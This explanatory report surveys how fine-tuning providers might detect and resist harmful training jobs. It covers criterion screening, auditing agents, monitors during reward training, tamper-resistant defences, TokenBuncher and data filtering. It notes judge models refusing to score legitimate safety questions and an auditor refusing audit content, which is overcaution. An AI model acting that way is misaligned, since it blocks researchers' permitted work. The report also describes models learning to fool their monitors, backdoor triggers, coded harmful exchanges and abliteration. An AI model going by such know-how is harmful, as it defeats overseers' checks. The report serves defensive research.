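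These individual complaints can't establish a false positive rate. People whose jobs pass have little reason to post about it, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the rejected files were as harmless as their owners believed.

Provider checks appear to cause a recurring problem for classifiers. A company that wants a model to recognize violent text has to train it on violent text, even though the finished model will only output a label. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes such a case. Microsoft rejected a classifier's validation file for violence, apparently because of 70 lines that the project needed. Ayala's organization already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on models in use, but that approval didn't cover the training checks.

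Amazon has a similar approval process, which lets businesses relax some of Nova's content moderation settings if their work involves sensitive material (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). The protections for children and privacy stay fixed. The approval covers processing and generating sensitive material, but AWS doesn't say whether it also applies to screening a training file.

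Tests of the finished model can also produce puzzling results. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another OpenAI customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step plans for analysing it. When a newly trained model failed OpenAI's safety tests, the customer retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, and the result failed too. The customer was told in the thread that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, and that they might need to wait a day or two before trying again.

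## How well could a provider screen the criterion itself?

Nobody has published a test of this. A provider could probably catch a criterion that openly asks for harmful answers, but evidence from similar tasks suggests that checking the text alone would flag many honest customers and miss criteria that are vague or harmful only in their effects. Checking the criterion alongside the answers it rewards looks more promising.

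A criterion is quicker to read than a training file, because it often fits on a page, while a training file can hold 50,000 examples. At one minute each, reviewing 100,000 criteria would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. The criterion also describes what the customer wants, which a file of prompts without answers may not reveal. On a service like OpenAI's, the reviewer could also check the criterion's wording against the practice answers and their scores, which the provider already holds.

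However, some honest aims look exactly like harmful ones. A security company may want a model that finds ways to break into its clients' software, and a criminal could submit the same criterion. The difference is who the customer is and whether the software's owner has agreed, and a reviewer can't learn either from the text. Vague criteria cause a different problem. A reviewer who reads "The customer should get what they asked for" can't know what people will ask for. "A good reply makes the reader want to buy" sounds harmless but can reward false claims.

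The provider may also have no complete text to review. If the grader combines a judge model with a program, the reviewer has to read the code too, because the code determines how much each score counts. If the customer computes the reward on their own server, the provider may receive only numbers.

### Reading the text

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) reports the closest test of this kind of screening. It examined whether language models could tell which of 225 plain-language requests broke a company's nine written policies, which covered matters such as private data and executable code. The harmless requests were written to resemble forbidden ones. For example, one policy banned access to temporary session files, and one harmless request was to store some working files temporarily.

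The best of six open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 55% of the time. This test was stricter than screening requires, because the model also had to name the policy that a request broke. If it only had to flag violations, it would have caught 97 of 105 and wrongly flagged 55 of 120 harmless requests. A small Llama model, told to weigh arguments on both sides, flagged only four harmless requests but missed 96 violations.

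A leading closed model would probably do better, and most real criteria would be easier to judge than these lookalikes. But the results suggest that a screener could catch most violations and still be unusable, because it would block nearly half of the legitimate requests that resemble them.

OpenAI has some experience reviewing plain-language aims. Its customers can set up a version of ChatGPT, called a custom GPT, by writing instructions rather than training the model, and OpenAI reviews custom GPTs before publishing them in its store. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 published custom GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and found that 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's policies.

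The 58.7% figure isn't the share of bad instructions that the review missed, because a single bad answer was enough to count and most violations came from behaviour already present in the underlying models, which the instructions tended to amplify. Stronger evidence against the review is that searching the store for "girlfriend" turned up chatbots openly designed for romantic companionship, which the policies prohibited. Those shouldn't have been hard to recognize, so OpenAI's problem there was enforcement more than detection.

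Because of reward hacking, even a careful reader of a criterion can't be sure what a model will learn from it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair loopholes in a rubric before training starts, and *CARE* (2026) updates the rubric as new loopholes appear during training. A provider could offer similar repairs to well-meaning customers, but they wouldn't stop someone who wants the harmful result.

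### Using the judge model as a checkpoint

The judge model reads the criterion and every answer it scores, so it could also refuse to take part in harmful training. OpenAI's *Graders*, a programming reference, includes an error code for a judge model's refusal. OpenAI could therefore count refusals and pause any job that had too many. But it would have little time to introduce this, because it is retiring its graders along with its fine-tuning service.

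There is little evidence on how often judges refuse, and it is mixed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) presents a Brazilian Portuguese model and uses Claude to score its answers on a general test. Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer was. Because the questions were meant to measure safety, these refusals blocked legitimate work.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4.1-mini scored dangerous advice as instructed, and an alignment experiment used the scores as its reward. Microsoft added the same model to the judges available in Foundry in April 2026. Neither study set out to measure how often judges refuse harmful criteria, but a provider can't assume that an ordinary judge model will refuse them.

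The effect of a refusal also depends on how the training program records it. If a judge declines to score one harmful answer in a group of four and the program gives that answer zero, GRPO would train the model away from it. If the judge declined all four, every score would be the same and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. If the program dropped the unscored answers instead, training could continue on the rest without anyone noticing. The Manacá researchers saw something similar in their test, where the average silently covered four questions instead of six. These effects follow from how GRPO works, but nobody has tested them as a safeguard.

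A provider could instruct its judge to reject harmful criteria. But it would have to avoid blocking customers who want to train a model to refuse harmful requests, since their judge must also read harmful requests and answers. The provider also loses this check if the customer runs the judge elsewhere.

### Sampling the answers that score well

A provider learns more from a sample of answers if it also looks at their scores. When a company trains a model to refuse, the model will produce some harmful answers, but the company's grader should give them low scores. If the harmful answers score high and the refusals score low, the training rewards harm, however the criterion is worded.

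The sample could be small if the harm is common. If 10% of high-scoring answers are harmful, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% are harmful, the chance falls to 18%, and the provider would need about 300 answers to raise it to 95%. The reviewer must also be able to recognize the harm. Spotting a false sales claim, for example, requires the product description.

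Some of the tools a provider would need already exist. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (Lee, 2025) describes automatic evaluations that Microsoft runs at each checkpoint to show customers their progress. A safety check could run at the same points. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reads individual training answers alongside the rubric and the overall training goal, checks the rubric for flaws and can record safety concerns. The method is meant to improve rubrics, so the paper does not measure how well it would catch malicious customers.

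In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the closest test of monitoring answers during reward training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks with loopholes in the reward. The model could cheat by overwriting programming tests, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or filling biographies with invented facts. To detect cheating, they used either a judge model or a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity) as a monitor. In the basic setup, the model lost reward whenever the monitor flagged an answer.

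On the programming task, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. Four judge models had performed about equally well on a fixed test beforehand, but the more capable ones remained more reliable during training. In runs monitored by a large Qwen model, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. The trained model had learned to exploit weaknesses that the judges shared.

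Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these monitors worked at least as well as the real ones, because random mistakes gave the model no pattern to exploit. A provider choosing a monitor therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many.

A provider that only watches the answers and keeps its verdicts out of the reward would have one advantage over these monitors, because the model would have no incentive to fool it. The customer would still have that incentive, and could revise a rejected criterion and try again. Wong and colleagues cut cheating by 23 percentage points in the medical task and 86 in the biographies, using a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training problems. But no method worked fully on every task without reducing performance somewhat, and the experiments involved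 one small model and faulty rewards, with no malicious customers.

The table compares the three places a provider could look. The comparison is an inference from the information available to each check, because nobody has tested the checks against one another.

| Kind of job | Text of the criterion | Judge model | High-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful aim | Should reveal it | May decline to score | Should reveal it |
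| Dual-use aim, such as security testing | Can't establish who the customer is | May decline honest work too | Show how dangerous the answers are, but not who will use them |
| Vague wording | Reveals little | Could flag individual answers | Show what the wording rewards in practice |
| Reward computed on the customer's server | Provider may never receive it | Provider may not run it | Available if the provider generates the answers and receives the scores |
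| Harm only in the effects, such as false sales claims | Looks harmless | Needs the facts and an instruction to check them | Reviewer needs the facts |

### Auditing the whole job

Researchers have built harmful training jobs that pass checks of one item at a time. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore gave a language model the whole job to investigate. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training examples, get a summary of the full dataset, and ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It could also run Python code and test the model with the 330 harmful requests from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' study, which it could adapt to check for a suspected problem. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

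Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks from published research, all using supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's service. Two produced models that obeyed harmful requests under a particular instruction, and two produced models that exchanged harmful messages in code. Another two taught a model to write insecure code, in one case only after a trigger. Of the last two, one tested whether the auditor could find a small amount of bad data in a large file, and the other tested whether it could find bad behaviour that one model had passed to another. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack files.

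The five harmless jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer (a collection of helpful answers), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined every job 20 times with each set of tools, making 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false positives | Attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate |
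|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Training data and questions, with ten audits and a second review | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The main result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, is promising but fragile. There were only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% rate means one wrong flag. If the provider could accept no wrong flags, detection with all the tools would fall to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues also used the same 13 jobs to choose the best tools and threshold and to calculate the reported detection rate.

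In the second review, which produced the steadier result, ten auditors examined a job separately, then another auditor read their reports and investigated further. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for one auditor using the same tools. But the false-positive result rests on only five harmless jobs, which can't represent all of a provider's honest customers. If a check flagged none of five randomly chosen harmless jobs, it could still flag up to 45% of all such jobs, at the 95% confidence level.

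Some of the false alarms were partly right. The auditor got harmful answers from the model trained on Alpaca, whose safety behaviour had weakened. The auditor also gave high risk scores to the teaching code, which could help an attacker, and to the protein data, which it mistook for false medical information. A provider might reasonably hold back the Alpaca model, but banning that customer would be a mistake.

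The auditor's own safety training can also hinder the audit. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet because Claude Opus 4, a more powerful model, had safeguards that made it refuse to engage with weapons-related content or openly coded messages.

None of the eight attacks used a reward, so these detection rates may not carry over to jobs that train against a criterion. The auditor relied heavily on example answers to decide what to try on the finished model. A reinforcement file may have no answers, so the auditor would have to work from the criterion and the practice answers. That could be easier if the criterion makes the aim plain, but harder if the criterion is vague or the provider doesn't have it.

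Later work offers ways to audit a model with less information about its training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They made about 600 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a known behaviour, and trained the add-on to report those behaviours. They then applied it to nine models that had been separately and covertly trained to answer harmful requests. A summarizing program turned the descriptions into five guesses per model. One of the guesses was right in 57.8% of attempts, and the method detected seven of the nine models at least once.

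The add-on needs neither the training data nor the criterion, so it might help when a customer computes the reward elsewhere. But Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that it has a high false positive rate, often reporting behaviours that a model doesn't have. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also works without the training data, by comparing the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible next words. Its auditor starts with a list of tasks that someone might have tampered with, though, and the method assumes that the tampered task is on the list.

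A provider that has the criterion could train its own copy of the model for comparison. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026), an auditor knew the original model and the reward but hadn't seen the customer's trained model. After training a copy, the auditor needed an average of 1.08 answers to tell that a Qwen model had been through this training. The reward depended only on answer length, so the test detected a change without having to judge whether it was harmful. A provider might adapt this method to check whether a customer's private reward matches the criterion they declared, though it would have to pay for the training twice.

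### When malicious jobs are rare

Even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag honest customers if few jobs are malicious. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are malicious. A check that catches 60% of malicious jobs and flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 60 malicious jobs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 60 of the 1,059 flags, or about 6%, would be correct.

The initial check would still be useful because malicious jobs would be about 57 times as common among the flagged jobs as among all jobs, and the provider could examine the 1,059 flagged jobs more closely. How much this helps depends on how well the second review separates real threats from false alarms.

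| Second review of the 1,059 flagged jobs | Malicious jobs confirmed | Harmless jobs wrongly confirmed | Share of confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 999 | 6% |
| Confirms 60% of malicious and 1% of harmless jobs | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Confirms 90% of malicious and 10% of harmless jobs | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| Confirms 90% of malicious and 50% of harmless jobs | 54 | 500 | 10% |

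The 78% assumes that the same check, run again, makes unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. A security company's job that looks malicious to one language model will probably look malicious to another, much as Wong and colleagues' judges shared weaknesses. The last row may be closer to what happens if the reviewer sees only the same text. A reviewer who can look at the practice answers, or ask the company for proof that its clients agreed to the testing, has a better chance of clearing the job.

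Cost is a smaller problem. Egler and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average, while their simpler audits cost about $1 each. At that price, auditing all 100,000 jobs would cost about $100,000. Repeating the audit ten times on the flagged jobs would add a little over $10,000, plus the cost of the final reviewer.

A filter that takes even less compute could run before the audit. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested one on records of what AI agents had done. In one simulated scenario, the filter cut the average number of full audits from 14.8 to 2.4, and the system still caught all ten attacks. Nobody has tried this on training criteria.

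Wrong flags also delay honest customers, as the complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest. In the illustration, they would hold up 999 harmless jobs. Most of those customers could probably explain their jobs if the provider asked. The 40 malicious jobs that the initial check missed would go ahead, because only flagged jobs would get a second review.

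## Can models or training runs be made to resist harmful criteria?

Developers and providers can make models and training runs partly resistant to harmful criteria. A provider that runs the training can limit how far the model changes, add its own safety score to the customer's reward, and repair the finished model. These measures could reduce the damage from harmful jobs that screening misses. A developer who publishes a model's weights must build in all protection before release, because users control what happens after the download. One new defence makes reward-based training much less effective, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training data also helps, but both have known weaknesses.

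*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences similarly. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need a provider to control the process, while those built into the model beforehand can also protect downloadable weights.

### Limiting drift on a hosted service

The drift penalty holds a model near its starting point, and a provider could set its strength, β, instead of leaving that to the customer. But a weak penalty does little, since Feng and colleagues kept a weak penalty in their harmful reward training and still removed most refusals.

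A strong penalty also limits what honest users can train a model to do. When the shop rewarded giving customers what they asked for, a β of 0.1 raised the share of answers handing over a neighbour's details from 10% to 98%. With β at 1, the same formula puts that share at about 17%. Now suppose the shop only wanted replies to include a delivery date, which 10% of them already did, and the judge scored replies 0.8 with a date and 0.2 without. With β at 1, the share with a date would also rise only to about 17%, so the shop would get little from the training it paid for.

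The provider must control the size of the scores as well. In the formula, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GRPO cancels this out by dividing the scores by their standard deviation, but some other training methods don't.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports the same trade-off in harmful fine-tuning. A weak limit failed to protect safety, and a strong one stopped the model from learning the customer's task. Its alternative applies a strong limit only to the tokens most closely tied to safety behaviour, so training on the customer's task can change the rest. This makes sense because a refusal depends heavily on its first few words.

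A test in *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) suggests that restricting specific changes during training can help a model resist harmful examples. Ordinary supervised training on such examples raised a Llama 2 model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a method from Qi and colleagues that mainly restricts changes to an answer's opening words, the rate reached only 4.6%. The test used supervised training on examples, so training on a harmful criterion might produce a different result. Protecting refusals also wouldn't stop a model from learning to make false sales claims, because models don't normally refuse to write sales pitches.

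### Adding a safety score to the reward

A provider could instead score every answer for safety and combine that score with the customer's. If someone asks for a neighbour's delivery details, the shop's model might hand them over, refuse, or offer to pass on a message.

| Answer | Customer's score | Safety score | Sum, safety weighted 0.5 | Sum, safety weighted 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
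| Hands over the details | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Offers to pass on a message | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With a safety weight of 0.5, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 0.5. Raising the weight to 2 raises the refusal's score to 2, above the harmful answer's. Multiplying the scores instead gives both answers zero, so a group containing only those two kinds of answer would teach the model nothing and leave its refusals roughly unchanged. The offer to pass on a message has the highest product, so multiplication can still reward a safe way of helping.

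If every answer is safe, the safety score doesn't affect training. Adding the same safety score to every answer's score changes nothing in GRPO, and multiplying by a safety score of 1 leaves the customer's scores unchanged. Most honest customers would therefore notice the safety score only when it wrongly marked a safe answer as unsafe.

A pharmacy's model might give a correct answer about a dose, which the pharmacy scores 1 but the safety scorer misclassifies as dangerous advice and scores 0.4. If the safety score is given a weight of 2 and added to the pharmacy's score, the answer gets 1.8 and a refusal gets 2, so the pharmacy pays for training that makes its chatbot less useful. Any weight between 1 and about 1.67 would favour the right answer both here and in the choice between handing over the details and refusing, but a provider couldn't count on its scorer's errors being this small.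 Multiplying the scores instead gives the pharmacy's answer 0.4 and the refusal zero, so it handles this kind of error better.

Both designs need limits on the customer's scores. If the customer could award 10 points instead of 1, their score for a harmful answer would outweigh a safety weight of 2. Multiplication fails if the customer can give negative scores, because a refusal scored −1 would rank below a harmful answer whose product is zero. A provider that receives scores from a customer's own server would have to convert them to a fixed range first.

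*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a scorer that could suit this job. It reads a written safety policy and an answer, then returns a graded score that reinforcement training can use. A provider could write one policy for pharmacies and another for shops without retraining the scorer. The paper reports that models trained with it avoided excessive refusals. But the scorer was built to make models safer, and a harmful criterion would push training toward harmful answers. The model would get the most reward by finding answers that satisfied the customer and that the scorer wrongly rated as safe, much as Wong and colleagues' models learned to exploit their monitors.

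### Repairing the model after training

A provider that can't prevent the damage may be able to undo it before releasing the model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that their responses to harmful content stayed correlated at above 0.77, while their behaviour on other material changed much more. Its method uses this surviving structure to restore refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes patching a customer's model with a single safety example, because earlier methods that mixed safety data into the training needed large curated datasets and a lot of computing.

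Repair can also make a model less safe. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), some repair methods raised the unsafety scores of models that already had robust safeguards. A provider that repaired every model automatically might make some of them worse, so it should test each model before and after repair.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They first tested whether reasoning makes models less safe by switching on written reasoning in four Qwen3 models, without changing their weights. This increased the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. They then tried to restore the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small model that its developers had trained heavily for reasoning.

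Their repair used a reward but not GRPO. In each round they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored the copies' answers, and moved the model towards the changes that scored well. A separate term pulled the weights back towards their starting values. The reward favoured refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and it counted harmful content in the written reasoning as well as in the answer. The training set contained 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

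On 200 other harmful prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% for the Qwen model that VibeThinker came from. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker a safety instruction during training and removed it for the test. The instruction made safe answers more common, so the reward had something to reinforce. Liu and colleagues may have lacked such answers when they tried and failed to repair a Llama model. But VibeThinker was also much easier to repair, because it had lost some safety through reasoning training and nobody had deliberately removed its refusals.

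The result is also preliminary. Latif and colleagues repaired one model, in one training run, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge both the training and the main test. They had also checked earlier versions of the method on the same test prompts. They didn't properly test whether the repaired model refused harmless requests more often, which is the side effect a customer would be most likely to notice.

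Repair won't last if the customer can download the weights, as on Tinker, and train the refusals away again.

### Making published weights harder to retrain

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards by further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the best-known attempts to increase it. During safety training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still behaves safely. The paper tested TAR against 26 supervised attacks on biosecurity safeguards and 24 each on chemical and cybersecurity safeguards, with 500 training steps per attack by default. TAR resisted many of them but was less reliable against fine-tuning methods that need fewer resources, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates not used during its training.

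According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that such defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but independent testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of attack, none of which used a reward. They searched for the most effective version of each attack, with 40 tries per model, and excluded any that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score on StrongREJECT above 0.74 out of 1. One of the defences, TAR, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the model it protected scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for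 the unprotected model.

They also applied seven defences themselves, with similarly poor results against full-strength attacks. A weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, was easier to resist. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of an attacked Qwen3 8B model from 0.56 to 0.07. A hosted service that screened out most harmful examples might face attacks closer to this weaker one, so such defences could be more useful there than in published weights.

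### Denying the reward a signal

Feng and colleagues found that four defences designed for supervised attacks mostly failed against reward-based training, losing their protection within 50 training steps. The researchers built TokenBuncher, published in November 2026, to make a model's refusals so uniform that there are no differences between answers for a harmful criterion to reward.

Entropy measures how varied a model's choice of next token is:

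entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible token. If two words are equally likely, entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of a reward-based update can't exceed a constant times the square root of average entropy. Because of the square root, this twelvefold fall in entropy lowers the limit by a factor of only about 3.5, so the defence has to bring entropy very close to zero.

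Their first attempt lowered entropy directly on a set of harmful requests. After reward-based training, the protected 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 42% of StrongREJECT's requests, compared with 79% without protection. Its answers had become predictable on the requests used to build the defence but still varied on some others.

TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defence too. The model answers harmful requests and earns a higher reward when its entropy is lower. On ordinary requests, the reward penalizes drift from the original model, which preserves normal variety. A second part, Token Noiser, spreads a small amount of random probability over the words the model is unlikely to use when it refuses. An attacker who pushes the model away from its refusal then amplifies the noise, and the answers turn into gibberish.

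Feng and colleagues attacked three protected models with four reward-based algorithms, including GRPO and proximal policy optimization. In every case, the share of harmful answers stayed below 2%. Without protection, the same training took it to between 68% and 86% on StrongREJECT. The results for Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO as the attack, also show what each defence costs:

| Defence | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT after the attack | School mathematics before the attack | Safe requests answered before the attack |
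|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 75.4% | 77.0% | 44.4% |
| CTRAP | 68.7% | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Booster | 57.2% | 69.0% | 75.6% |
| SEAM | 71.9% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.3% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The last column comes from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. TokenBuncher worsens results there only slightly, and a smaller protected Qwen model could still learn new harmless tasks from examples or rewards. This matters to providers that sell fine-tuning, because their customers need to be able to train the model.

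Feng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. Training for 500 steps didn't help the attacker, and neither did rewarding higher entropy. But the share of harmful answers rose to about 14% when the harmful training requests used role-play and invented scenarios unlike those in the defence's own training. Adding some of those requests to the defence brought the share back below 1%. A developer who publishes the weights can do that only before release, while a hosted provider could keep updating its model.

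An attacker can also start with supervised training, which doesn't depend on varied answers, and then switch to training with a reward. This made the protected model more harmful but also damaged its general abilities. Adding SEAM, one of the defences that had failed on its own, increased that damage. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the combination still isn't a complete defence. They also ran all the published tests themselves, and outside testing can considerably change how well a defence appears to work, as it did for TAR.

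TokenBuncher protects only against criteria that reward answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. By design, it doesn't reduce the variety in ordinary answers, so a customer could still train a protected model to invent product details to increase sales. It could also hinder a security company that has a legitimate reason to train away some refusals.

### Attacks that need no training

Defences against fine-tuning can fail against attacks that don't use fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM, against abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove refusals. They also tried supplying the first words of a compliant answer, which had much less effect on the larger models.

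On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate of a Llama 3.1 8B model protected by SEAM from 2% to 73%. With TAR protecting the same model, the rate rose from 5% to 26%. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, so they overstate how well any single version works. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved on average 85% of the full success rate, so an attacker doesn't need to try all 96. TAR's apparent advantage is uncertain because, on another set of requests, the paper reports the attack success rate against TAR after abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

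Kuo and colleagues made resistance to abliteration part of safety training, which reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%. They didn't test TokenBuncher, and in their main experiments Feng and colleagues attacked it only through further training, so it's unclear how well it resists abliteration. Kuo and colleagues think the underlying problem is that these safeguards suppress answers but leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

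### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version of the filter they then used a small classifier to choose which of those to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

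They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of supervised training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those defences but didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models.

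That attack is large by research standards but inexpensive, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and say it is unclear whether having to find suitable training text would hinder an attacker much.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on biological threat questions when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

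On a hosted service, this weakness could be useful. The provider could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when trusted researchers are using it. Legitimate users of a downloaded model would have to find the missing material themselves. The stricter filter removed over 8% of the documents, and many of those were harmless.

Two newer studies use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' other knowledge. They report that filtering slowed their largest models' learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute.

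That figure describes how poorly the original training taught the subject, and teaching it afterwards can take much less training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a filtered model with about a billion parameters to the level of an unfiltered one. The attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering. The paper's own method filters documents and also, at regular intervals during the original training, adjusts the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, over 20 times the amount needed after document filtering alone.

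The advantage was about threefold for the smallest model and grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the billion-parameter model. The suppression also made the model slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Filtering can't replace refusals in every field. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole areas of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. It may also be hard to remove knowledge of how to attack computers without removing knowledge of how to defend them.

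Of the defences built into models, only TokenBuncher and the four it was compared with faced reward-based attacks in these studies:

| Defence | Reward-based attacks | Supervised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TokenBuncher | Below 2% harmful answers in the main tests, about 14% with unfamiliar requests | Tested as a first stage before a reward; the model became more harmful but less capable |
| RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster, SEAM | Protection gone within 50 steps | Designed for these; Booster failed at full strength |
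| TAR | None | Slightly less harm, at a large cost in ability |
| *From Shallow to Deep*'s own defence | None | 1.8% attack success after training on harmful examples |
| Data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | None | Resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
| DETER | None | 2.09 million tokens to undo |

Data filtering might protect better against training on a harmful criterion than against training on harmful text, because a model that never learned a procedure will rarely produce a correct answer for the reward to reinforce. If the judge checks only whether an answer complies, the training could reward confident, made-up answers, as it did in Kabir and Tiganj's experiments. An attacker could get around the filtering by giving the model a search tool during training, so that it learned to look up missing information.

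## What misuse of fine-tuned open-weight models is documented, and what would easier training add?

The clearest evidence of harm from fine-tuned open-weight models concerns child sexual abuse imagery, where investigators have found models trained to depict known victims. For text models, researchers have counted thousands of versions modified not to refuse requests and found some of them inside criminal software, but little published evidence links any of them to a particular crime. None of these studies reports a model trained to meet a written criterion.

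Easier training would probably add little for people who only want a model that never refuses, because they can already download one for free. It could matter more to people who want behaviour that no published model has.

Models are much easier to count than harms, so the evidence gets thinner from left to right in most rows of this table.

| Kind of model | Exists | Downloaded | Used | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
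| Image models of real adults | Tens of thousands | Millions of times | Likely, but nobody can count the images | Rarely traced to a particular model |
| Image models for child abuse material | Hundreds on one forum | No count | Yes | Images of known victims |
| Text models without refusals | Thousands | Millions of times | In published software and on open servers | Anecdotes |
| Criminal chatbots built on open models | Dozens of services and adverts | No count | Some have paying customers | Few traced crimes |

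### Images of real people

A deepfake model usually depicts one person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share AI models. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of which made realistic pictures of a named person. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers also manually reviewed 15,349 versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of them depicted identifiable people, 96% of whom were women.

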